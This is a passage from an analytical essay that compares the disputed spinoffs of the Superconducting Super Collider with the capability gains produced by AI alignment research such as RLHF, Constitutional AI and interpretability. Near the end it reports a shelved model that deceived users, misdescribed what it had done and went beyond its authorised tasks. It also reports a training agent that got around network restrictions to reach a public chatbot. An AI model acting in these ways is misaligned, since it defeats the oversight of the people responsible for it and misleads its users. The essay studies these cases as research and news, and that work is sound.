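Philip Anderson, another Nobel laureate, studied condensed matter, such as solids and liquids. He accused Energy Department officials of "deliberately misleading Congress and the public" about MRI, and was sad to see particle physicists he admired go along with it.

He also told Congress in 1989 that, dollar for dollar, his own field had "spun off a lot more billions" than particle physics. This too was a spinoff argument. It was plausible, since condensed-matter physics produced the transistor, but nobody had measured the total.

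Anderson said that particle physics received about ten times as much money per person as other fields. CBO's figures suggest a smaller gap. Particle physicists made up about 3% of the country's basic research scientists and received 6.6% of federal money for basic science, a little over twice the average per person. But other fields had good reason to worry about the collider, because CBO expected construction to cost about $600 million a year for five years, equal to 13% of all federal spending on basic research in the physical sciences.

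Other critics opposed the collider without disputing its spinoffs. Rustum Roy, a materials scientist at Pennsylvania State University, called particle physicists "spoiled brats" for wanting such a machine when the government was running deficits of $200 billion a year. James Krumhansl, a Cornell physicist who was president of the American Physical Society in 1989, told the New York Republican Sherwood Boehlert that the collider's value was "highly overrated". Boehlert became the collider's chief opponent in the House.

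Jeffreys argued that by-products could justify the collider only if they were worth more than what private companies would produce with the same money, which is the right comparison. His evidence on spinoffs in general was weaker. He claimed that a 1974 National Academy of Engineering study had refuted the spinoff argument, but the study found little economic effect "with a few exceptions". If those exceptions included integrated circuits, they could outweigh everything else.

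### Why Congress changed its mind

The House backed the collider by more than three to one in 1989 and voted to end it three years later, so the main causes of the change probably appeared or got worse between those votes.

Several factors contributed to the collider's cancellation. The official cost rose by 40%, although an Energy Department official had said in 1989 that the department would build the collider for $5.9 billion or not at all. A 1990 law capped several kinds of spending, including research, and barred Congress from moving defence savings into the other categories. The collider therefore had to compete with other domestic programmes during a recession. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and Kevles considers the end of the Cold War decisive, because particle physicists had long benefited from the belief that their work might matter for national security. Dave Durenberger,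 a Republican senator from Minnesota, said that he would have continued to fund the collider if the country had still faced a rival like the Soviet Union.

The government had expected about $1.7 billion in foreign contributions, but by 1992 it had only a pledge of $50 million in goods and services from India. Early in 1993, the energy secretary drafted a letter for Clinton to send to Japan's prime minister, asking for $1 billion. Clinton's advisers objected that the letter might suggest the collider mattered more to him than Japanese aid to Russia, and he never sent it.

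The election of new members who had promised to cut spending is a popular but weaker explanation for the cancellation. Senator Bennett Johnston of Louisiana blamed these members, elected in 1992, and they did vote heavily against the collider. But the House had rejected it before they arrived, and in October 1993 the longer-serving members alone voted against it by 200 to 111.

Poor management probably worsened the project's defeat but was not its original cause. The project lacked a proper system for tracking costs until 1992, and the physicists clashed with engineers recruited from the defence industry. The General Accounting Office published its most damaging report in May 1993, almost a year after the first defeat. Representative John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, then said the project's contract mismanagement was among the worst he had seen.

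Texas had also won the collider well before the 1989 vote, so the concentration of jobs there cannot explain the change by itself. But in 1989 companies in many states still hoped for contracts. Don Ritter, a Pennsylvania Republican who had criticised the collider for years, became quieter while two companies based in his state were competing to help build it, according to Physics Today's *At Last, Congress Agrees to Build SSC After Texas-Type Wheeling and Dealing* (1989). The laboratory later placed 20,000 orders in 46 states, but most were small, and five states received the great majority of the money.

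Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb, who wrote a history of the project, estimate that building it in Texas instead of next to Fermilab added about $2 billion to the cost, because the laboratory had to start from nothing. Riordan concludes that the project was too large for any one country, and the LHC is good evidence for his view. The LHC's cost in Swiss francs rose by more than half, but CERN's governments had made long-term commitments and didn't vote each year on whether to cancel it.

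He also thinks a collider with half the energy would probably have survived. That is harder to believe, because it would have been much closer in energy to the LHC, and he explains why American physicists feared that comparison. The House rejected the project by 139 votes in its final vote, so it is doubtful that fixing any one problem would have saved it.

### The space station survived by one vote

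On 23 June 1993, the House voted on whether to cancel NASA's space station, a day before it voted to end the collider. The station survived by 216 votes to 215. It was more expensive than the collider, had gone further over budget and had also lost its Cold War purpose.

One important difference was jobs. According to AIP's *Looking Back* (1993), the space station supported far more jobs than the collider, and in more places. A spokesman for the collider said that it was big enough to be visible but not big enough for its jobs to protect it. The station also had foreign partners, including Japan, and later in 1993 the administration brought in Russia, which gave the project a new diplomatic purpose.

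Supporters promised spinoffs from both the collider and the space station. In 1991, when both projects were seeking money for the following year, the underlying issue in the debates was how their payoffs compared, according to The Scientist. Promises of spinoffs therefore don't explain why only the station survived. But the comparison is weak evidence, since the station would also have been cancelled if one supporter had changed sides.

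### Where the money went

Cancelling the Superconducting Super Collider saved nothing in the first year. Congress provided $640 million for that year's termination costs, the same amount the administration had requested to continue construction. Critics who want a project cancelled often assume that the money will go to something better, but in this case it first went to closing the project down.

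Neither Kevles nor Physics Today reports that Congress moved the later savings to condensed-matter physics or any other field. Congress continued to provide substantial funding for basic physics and approved some new particle physics projects, but physics jobs had been getting scarcer since about 1990, and the cancellation made this worse. Opponents in the House had mostly talked about the deficit. One case can't establish how likely money saved by cancelling a project is to reach a better programme, but here the chance seems to have been low.

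The United States pursued the physics more cheaply by contributing about $530 million to the Large Hadron Collider, which found the Higgs boson at about half its design energy.

### Did the spinoff claims make a difference?

Jeffreys thought that political support for the collider rested largely on its potential spinoffs. The 1989 vote doesn't fit this view very well. Physics Today attributed the large majority in favor to lobbying, contracts and deals. The collider's money was in a bill that also funded 40 new water projects, and members were reluctant to offend Tom Bevill, the subcommittee chairman who controlled them. Robert Roe, a New Jersey Democrat, had threatened to oppose the collider until its Texan supporters helped him get $25.3 million more for fusion research, mostly to benefit a laboratory in his state. *Quark Barrel Politics*, an article written while Congress was considering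 the proposal, complained that few people in the discussions cared much about quarks, and said they were interested in local spending and a "curious notion" of research as a way to stimulate growth.

Spinoff claims may still have helped. A member who wanted contracts for a district needed a more respectable public reason to support the collider, and cancer treatment could serve as one. But supporters made similar claims throughout, so these claims cannot explain why support fell from 331 votes to 143. At most, they may have kept a few members voting for the collider both times.

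There is better evidence that the claims did some harm. Physics Today reported that talk of treating cancer with particle beams "backfired", because it left some members thinking the collider's main practical purpose was to cure cancer. In 1992 Boehlert assured the House that the collider would not cure cancer, solve male-pattern baldness or win the World Series for the Chicago Cubs. The claims about MRI also gave Anderson and Bloembergen something specific to refute. Because both had won Nobel Prizes, members without scientific training could cite them without judging the physics.

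Promising valuable technology may also have made it harder to find foreign partners. In 1989 both sides in the House wanted other countries to help pay, but neither wanted to share the spinoffs. Lawmakers noted in that year's final bill that foreign contributors would probably expect a share of the technology. It was hard to ask Japan for $1 billion while telling voters that the project would help American companies compete against Japanese ones. Japan also had many other reasons for its reluctance, including its own economic and political troubles.

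By 1993, spinoffs had little place in the debate over the collider. AIP's *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding* (1993) quotes nine members who spoke before the June vote. All five opponents talked about cost or the deficit, and none disputed the claims about spinoffs. Of the four supporters, only Fazio promised large payoffs. Fred Upton, a Michigan Republican, granted some scientific benefit but thought the country couldn't afford the project. AIP chose the quotations, so they may not be typical, but its list of nine reasons for the cancellation didn't include doubts about spinoffs either.

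Nobody can know how the votes would have gone without the spinoff claims, and few members of Congress recorded which arguments persuaded them. Boehlert, an exception, traced his opposition to a conversation with a former officer of the American Physical Society, presumably Krumhansl, who doubted that the collider was worth its price.

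## How AI alignment research has produced capability gains

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. For example, researchers study how to stop a system from lying about what it has done or helping someone build a weapon. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts this with mainstream AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, whereas alignment researchers have to show that a system will not do certain things even when someone tries to make it.

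Alignment research is meant to make AI systems safe, but it can also make them more capable. A system that does what its user asks is more useful than one that doesn't, and someone who finds out how a system works inside may see how to build a better one. Such gains are called capability externalities. As with spinoffs, the test is whether the gain began in alignment research and how much later it would have come otherwise.

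### Learning from human comparisons

The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. This works well for a game with a score, but nobody can write a formula for a good backflip or a helpful answer, and a program may exploit a crude formula without doing what its designer wanted.

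Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind replaced the formula with human judgement in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a program playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot, and people picked the better clip. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the program trained to earn high rewards from it. People continued to compare new clips as the program trained, which kept it from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

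The reward model gives each clip a total reward, R, and predicts the choice between clips A and B like this:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Chess ratings predict winners in a similar way. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible.

This took little human time. People typically needed three to five seconds to make a comparison, and no experiment with real human feedback used more than about five hours of it. An hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

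The team had alignment in mind, and cited concerns that AI systems might pursue objectives that don't match human values. But they did not invent learning from preferences. They acknowledged a long line of earlier work and said their algorithm followed the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, also describes the 2017 work as an extension of earlier methods to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. The earlier experiments had involved much simpler tasks, so alignment researchers deserve credit for making the idea work at scale, much as Berners-Lee deserves credit for combining hypertext with the internet.

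### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought human evaluations were too expensive to be a practical way to train AI. He wanted to try the method on language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text. A prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI, which finished its first language model project in 2019. Christiano later took over the team and improved the method until it seemed ready to use in products. Ryan Lowe eventually led that effort.

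That effort produced InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to continue text from the internet. GPT-3 often continued an instruction instead of following it. When they asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with more requests for stories.

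They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned their preferences.
3. The language model practised on new prompts and adjusted itself to score well with the reward model.

Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. On tasks where the answer should have used only information in the prompt, InstructGPT added made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT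 model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. The researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models.

Much of the gain probably came from making GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use. The contractors judged answers to prompts mostly from customers, and nearly half of those were requests to generate text, where following the request matters a lot. The result does not show that the small model knew more than the large one.

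At first, the training also made the model worse on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers called this an alignment tax, meaning the performance, money or time given up to build an AI system in the safer way. They recovered most of the lost performance by mixing in some of GPT-3's original kind of training, although InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on a few tests.

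The tax can also be negative if the safer system works better. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic, which found that models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some capability from this kind of training, while larger models gained. A commenter on the essay objects that the same technique can be used for either safety or capability. The commenter expects that if raters rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harmlessness, capability would not suffer and would probably improve, so the safety part still reduces capability.

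InstructGPT supports this objection. It usually followed harmful instructions, and when asked to be toxic, it was more toxic than GPT-3. The technique used to train it came from alignment research, but most of the technique's commercial value did not depend on making the model refuse requests.

### How much sooner did ChatGPT arrive?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and described it as a sibling of InstructGPT. OpenAI had trained it using the same three steps, with conversations added to the training data. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months, and Google and Microsoft hurried to release competing products.

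In a comment on Christiano's essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, argues that human feedback was nearly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guesses that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He doubts that others would soon have done the same work, because by his account no other company focused on capabilities used the method in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. The gap was actually almost two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

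Christiano replies that training on good examples of conversations, without reinforcement learning, would have had a very similar effect. He thinks it mattered more that ChatGPT was a conversational assistant, that anyone could easily use it, and that people had not noticed how good language models had become. He guesses that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

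Google's experience with LaMDA gives Christiano some support. In May 2021 Google announced LaMDA, a fluent chatbot that it had improved with ratings and examples from paid workers, without reinforcement learning. Google did not release it widely at the time, so something other than a lack of human-feedback training kept such products from the public.

But other evidence supports Habryka. In September 2022, DeepMind presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human preferences. Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI, helped lead the work. Alignment researchers had therefore also produced ChatGPT's closest competitors. The field as a whole deserves more credit than any one team, as with the photon-counting chips that grew out of LHC detectors.

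The two estimates also measure different things. ChatGPT could have arrived a year early while bringing powerful AI forward by only days, because AI progress also depends on chips, data and other research. Nobody has measured how much later a popular chatbot would otherwise have arrived, but several months to a year or two seems plausible, since Google already had the technology and competitors had good reason to release something similar.

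### What developers have added since

Companies now train language models only partly on human comparisons, and developers use AI systems to make many of the comparisons. In 2023 Stanford researchers published direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model.

The biggest change came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced its first, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek said it had trained its R1 model largely by rewarding correct answers to maths and programming problems, which a computer can check. Rewarding a program for a correct result is a much older idea than alignment research, so the field deserves little credit for it. The field may deserve some credit for the software and experience that companies gained from using reinforcement learning on language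 models.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* claims more. It cites o1 as the strongest evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, instead of only the final answer, improves both capability and alignment. It also notes that o1 did four times better on a difficult test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. But OpenAI has not published enough about o1's training to confirm that the company rewarded individual steps, and DeepSeek reported trying the approach without success.

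### Training on written principles

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in December 2022. Its researchers wrote a short list of principles, had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers to fit them, and trained the model on the rewritten answers. Next, an AI system replaced human judges in comparing pairs of answers for harmfulness, using the same principles. The resulting model was less harmful than one trained with human feedback, and less evasive, since it explained its objections instead of just declining to answer.

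The useful by-product was cheaper training data. A company can use the same method to train for qualities unrelated to safety, such as clear summaries. In 2023 Google researchers found that people liked summaries from a model trained on AI feedback about as much as those from a model trained on human feedback.

The specific method came from alignment research, but others were close to the broader idea of using a language model to produce its own training data. In the same month, a team led by researchers at the University of Washington published Self-Instruct, in which GPT-3 wrote its own instructions and example answers and became much better at following instructions. Self-Instruct did not use principles or comparisons made by an AI, but it suggests that Anthropic brought the general idea forward by months at most.

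### Interpretability and new architectures

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network produces its answers. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic's team studied small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and described parts they called induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier appearance of the current word and copies whatever followed it. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text, the head helps the model predict "Potter" when "Harry" appears again. The researchers argued that induction heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

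Designers of rival architectures soon used the finding. Transformers need a lot of computation on long texts because they compare every word with every earlier one. In December 2022 a group of mostly Stanford researchers tested more efficient designs on a task based on induction heads. The designs performed badly, so the group developed a new one, called H3, to fix the weakness. A year later, Albert Gu and Tri Dao used a similar test for their Mamba architecture, which learned the task on sequences of 256 items and could then do it on sequences of about a million.

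These citations establish the origin, but like patent citations, they don't show how much the earlier work contributed. AI researchers had used copying and recall tests since at least 2014, and the H3 team also used a recall task from outside interpretability. The team would probably have found the same weakness without the research on induction heads, perhaps a little later. The practical value has also been modest so far, because most widely used language models still rely on transformers, although some companies combine them with Mamba-style layers.

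### Robustness

A robust system keeps working when its input is unusual or when someone is trying to mislead it. In 2013 researchers showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misidentify an image. The usual defence is adversarial training, which includes altered images in the training data, but it often makes the network less accurate on ordinary images.

In 2019 Google researchers found a way to avoid this drawback. Their network processed altered images partly separately from ordinary ones, and its accuracy on a standard test of ordinary images rose by about 0.7 percentage points. This capability gain came from robustness research, but it is a weak example of a by-product of alignment research, because researchers in computer security and ordinary machine learning had done most of the underlying work.

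Other robustness work improves safety without much effect on capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) cites methods that made models much more robust without necessarily making them more capable in general. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than greater capability alone would predict.

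### What the benchmarks measure

Ren and colleagues tried to find out which safety tests mainly measure capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and combined them into one capability score, choosing the weights that best captured the differences between the models. This score explained about 71% of the variation in the results. They then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety test. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

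| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes | 0.62 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 0.29 |
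| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so several of these safety tests track capability about as closely as a capability test does. A company could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model and present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

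These figures don't measure how much capability alignment research has produced, because they compare finished models. The correlation of 0.79 would be the same whether alignment research had made the models more capable or larger models were simply better at pleasing people. The results do show that it is easy to credit alignment research with gains from ordinary scaling, just as the Chapman study counted billions of dollars of aircraft sales towards NASA's total.

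Newer studies also give mixed results. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which is a kind of alignment tax. However, some of the patterns came from the design of the tests, because benchmarks graded by a language model tended to correlate with one another whatever they were supposed to measure.

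*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' capability with two knowledge tests. Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer service tasks across 20 models. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models but only −0.16 in an expanded group of 40, and the difference could be due to chance. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety.

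More capable models therefore seem to be better at knowing what is right and at pleasing users, but they do not reliably behave more safely. If so, research that trains models to satisfy people is more likely to improve capabilities as a by-product than research on deception or blackmail is.

A better way to measure the by-product is to train the same model with and without an alignment technique and compare the results, as Ouyang and colleagues did. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested automated methods for fixing ten alignment failures and checked whether the models kept their abilities in maths, college-level knowledge and following instructions. The paper acknowledges that the fixes may harm abilities outside those three, but they could also have improved some.

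### Getting a model released

Alignment research can also affect when customers get a more capable model. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after it did badly in internal safety tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always accurately describe what it had done, and went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that it sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

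The model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and preventing unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there is a trade-off "for anything regarding safety and alignment". OpenAI plans to investigate what went wrong and keep refining the underlying model, which could help with later versions of GPT-6.

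OpenAI could release a model it would otherwise have kept back if alignment researchers find a way to keep the model within its limits without making it give up too easily. Customers would gain capability the model already had, so the researchers would not have to make it more intelligent.

How much credit they deserve depends on the comparison. Suppose that a shelved model would be worth $200 million a month more to users than the one they already have, and that an alignment team's fix allows the company to release it in January instead of April. The fix is then worth $600 million, or $300 million if the team did half the work. But without any alignment research, the company might have had no tests for the model to fail, and might have released it in October. Compared with that, alignment research delayed the model by three months and cost users $600 million, before counting any harm that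 the delay prevented. (All these figures are invented.)

The second comparison is probably too harsh, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions would be worth less to them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the related point that alignment problems may hold back capability research, because developers cannot make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems to automate research.

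OpenAI had already had this problem during training. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to work offline got around the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, a monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had more precautions in place. Research that makes such agents easier to monitor or control could therefore bring forward the next model's training as well as its release.

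## Whether capability gains count for or against alignment research

People who argue about the by-products of space exploration and particle physics disagree about their size and who deserves the credit, but they agree that the by-products are worth having. They may dispute how much Fermilab's wire orders sped up the arrival of MRI scanners, for example, but not whether getting the scanners sooner was good. People do disagree about whether it would be good for alignment research to help companies build more capable AI sooner. Those who want faster progress would count that as a benefit, while those who think AI is already arriving too fast for anyone to make it safe would count it as a harm.

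People who worry about the speed of AI development often appeal to differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Alignment research would be an obvious candidate if it did not also speed up the systems people want protection from.

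### Work that more people cannot speed up

Researchers often defend alignment research by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities, so it does good on balance. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk, rejects this defence. He uses a simple model of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

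Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that many people can work on at once. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A project that brings AGI forward by two years would make success impossible, even if it completed all 900 person-years of divisible work, because only 24 years would remain for the 25-year pieces.

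Soares thinks the slow parts of alignment research are theoretical. He compares them to general relativity and to fields where a better framework came only after a new generation had grown up with the flawed one. Observing how today's systems behave is much easier to divide among researchers, and he thinks most current alignment work is closer to that. Gaining two units of alignment progress for each unit of capability progress is a bad trade if the alignment progress is of a kind that was never in short supply.

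The model depends heavily on its assumption that AGI is 26 years away. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, and if it were ten years away, the slow work would fail anyway. Soares expects AGI sooner than the model assumes, and thinks 25 years is fast for this kind of work. On those views, saving a few weeks helps only if something else delays AGI. MIRI now argues for such a delay, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes its call to halt AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem. The argument is stronger if nobody knows how long the slow work will take, because each lost month then removes a small chance of finishing in time.

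*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to value time that does not depend on 25-year projects. AI systems can help with safety research, but if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the systems at each level of capability, so they get less safety research done before the next level arrives.

### Christiano's defence

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano accepts that his work on human feedback sped up AI, and guesses that it accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, or a few days. He thinks it was worth it, because the field could not work productively on harder problems without solving the basic ones. Some proposals for supervising very capable AI, such as having two systems debate in front of a human judge, also train a model on expensive human judgements, so researchers first had to show that this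 was practical. He also thinks that a field that avoided everything useful to companies would never learn to put its ideas into practice.

He doubts that avoiding the work would have gained much time, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and investment would have jumped later, when systems were closer to being dangerous. He also expects most useful safety research to happen close to that point, so time lost early matters less. He compares holding back useful AI to opposing improvements to the tax code to keep the public hating taxes.

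Christiano's argument with Oliver Habryka, who blamed human feedback for much of ChatGPT's effect on investment, narrowed as they talked. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so the $10 billion he attributed to ChatGPT was 2 to 5% of it. Christiano probably agreed with that. He estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment. He also worried that Google and Microsoft had joined the race, which would make regulation harder.

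The benefits are uncertain too. Christiano says the objection he finds most compelling is that most of the follow-up methods did not work well on models the size of GPT-3. He had expected methods such as debate to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than those the methods turned out to need. As a result, the early start led to less safety research than he had hoped.

### Safety methods that companies want

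Supporters of a negative alignment tax regard capability gains as an advantage. They argue that companies will keep building more capable AI whatever alignment researchers want. If a safety method also improves products, even companies that care little about safety have to adopt it to stay competitive. Their main example is human feedback, which all the leading companies adopted.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) agrees that developers are more likely to use a safety method if it is easy to add and barely reduces capabilities. Its own method adds synthetic text to a model's training data, with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. But this suggests that a method does not have to improve capabilities for companies to adopt it. They have little reason to refuse a method with almost no downside, and adopting it does not speed up anyone's progress. A capability gain helps safety only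 when a company would not otherwise adopt the method.

Critics also point out that a method can improve products while leaving dangerous AI easier to build than safe AI. A company can use human feedback to train a program that removes spam or one that writes it, and writing it is probably easier. Supporters reply that AI development is racing ahead anyway, so a method that steers companies towards safer systems is better than none. They still think it is unwise to advance capabilities before such methods exist.

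### Nielsen's case against practical alignment work

Nielsen (2023) calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist" in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*. His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016 that users easily got to say terrible things. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, he thinks, newspapers would still be giving AI minor mentions on page 19. He compares alignment methods to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb explodes, because nobody would build bombs that went off at random. He concludes that most concrete alignment work is also capabilities work, and he thinks treating the two as opposites has led to bad funding decisions.

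He doesn't estimate how much time was lost because of this. Companies had other ways to make a chatbot polite, such as filters and training on good examples, so alignment research cannot account for the whole difference between Tay and ChatGPT.

Nielsen (2025) makes a more important objection in *ASI existential risk*, one that would apply even if alignment succeeded. He argues that the main danger is the power that superintelligent AI would give its users, for example to design a pandemic virus. Safety training does not remove that power, and other people can undo the training. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain an open model to be far more helpful to someone making pandemic agents. Companies fund alignment because it helps them sell AI, but protections that help everyone, such as preventing the spread of dangerous technologies,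 are underfunded.

In 2023 Nielsen was torn about whether people should do alignment work. By 2025 he believed that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he desperately hoped he was wrong.

Recent position papers also question how much alignment research improves safety. Großmann argues that individually aligned AI systems can still do harm through their effects on one another and on institutions. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that some alignment work may increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that reliably obeys its user will also obey a malicious one. *Position* (2026) warns that censors can use alignment methods. But neither of these last two papers calls for the research to stop. *Position* mentions suicides linked to poorly aligned chatbots and predicts that alignment will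 matter more as AI acts with less supervision.

### People who want AI sooner

*Positive Alignment* (2026) credits the successes of safety research with increasing the use of AI around the world, and counts this as an achievement. One of those successes is that models now refuse more than 97% of harmful requests, up from almost none for the first language models. Most customers would probably agree, because an assistant that follows instructions benefits them just as CERN's free software benefits a bank.

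Even someone worried about human extinction might want AI sooner. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that superintelligent AI could reduce other dangers, such as those from synthetic biology. Delaying it tends to reduce the total risk only if the risk from AI is high relative to the others. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and safe AI would remove them. A year's delay then reduces the total risk only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points.

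### The value of a month

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a way to estimate what a month is worth to people who think the risk from AI is high. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an 18-month period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything. His main inputs come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development goes at full speed, and at about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats the capped case as a 12-month pause at the start.

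In his model, the value of one more month before development continues is:

value of a month = m × A − w

Here m is the rate at which safety research reduces later danger, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of running the existing AI for another month. Gan measures danger as accumulated hazard, so a 75% chance of catastrophe is 1.386. At the start, the value of a month is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, so a month removes about 8% of the danger.

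This figure reflects the AI Futures Project's judgements and Gan's assumptions. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Gan also leaves capability gains from safety research out of his comparison of pauses, but they are easy to add:

net benefit = G − M × v

An alignment method removes a share G of the danger but brings dangerous AI forward by M months, each of which would have removed a share v of the danger. The method breaks even when M = G/v. If it removes 4% of the danger and a month would have removed 8%, it is worth having as long as it brings dangerous AI forward by less than half a month.

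With v at 8%, Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks would be equivalent to about 2 to 7% of the danger, and Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks to about 15 to 30%. These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, so only part of them should be attributed to human feedback. Human feedback might plausibly have removed 2% of the danger, directly or by helping later research. A 15% reduction is much less plausible, because others can undo the training and human feedback does not reliably detect deception.

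But a month lost in 2022 was probably worth less than a month in Gan's scenario, because researchers did not yet have the dangerous systems to study. If it was worth only 2%, Habryka's estimate would imply a loss of about 4 to 7%.

Gan also uses the model to address Christiano's claim that late safety research is more useful. If research always reduces danger at the same rate and its results remain useful, the best time for a year-long pause is the beginning. Gan then assumes that research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and that half of what researchers learn from the earliest models stops being useful. The best time to pause moves to just after month nine, which reduces the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points. Pausing at the beginning is almost as good, with a reduction of 44.8 points.

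*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI may speed up safety research less than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure.

### Would somebody else have done it?

Christiano also argues that others would have developed human feedback sooner or later. This reduces both the harm his work did and the credit it deserves for safety benefits. If another team would have invented the same method a month later, both would be small.

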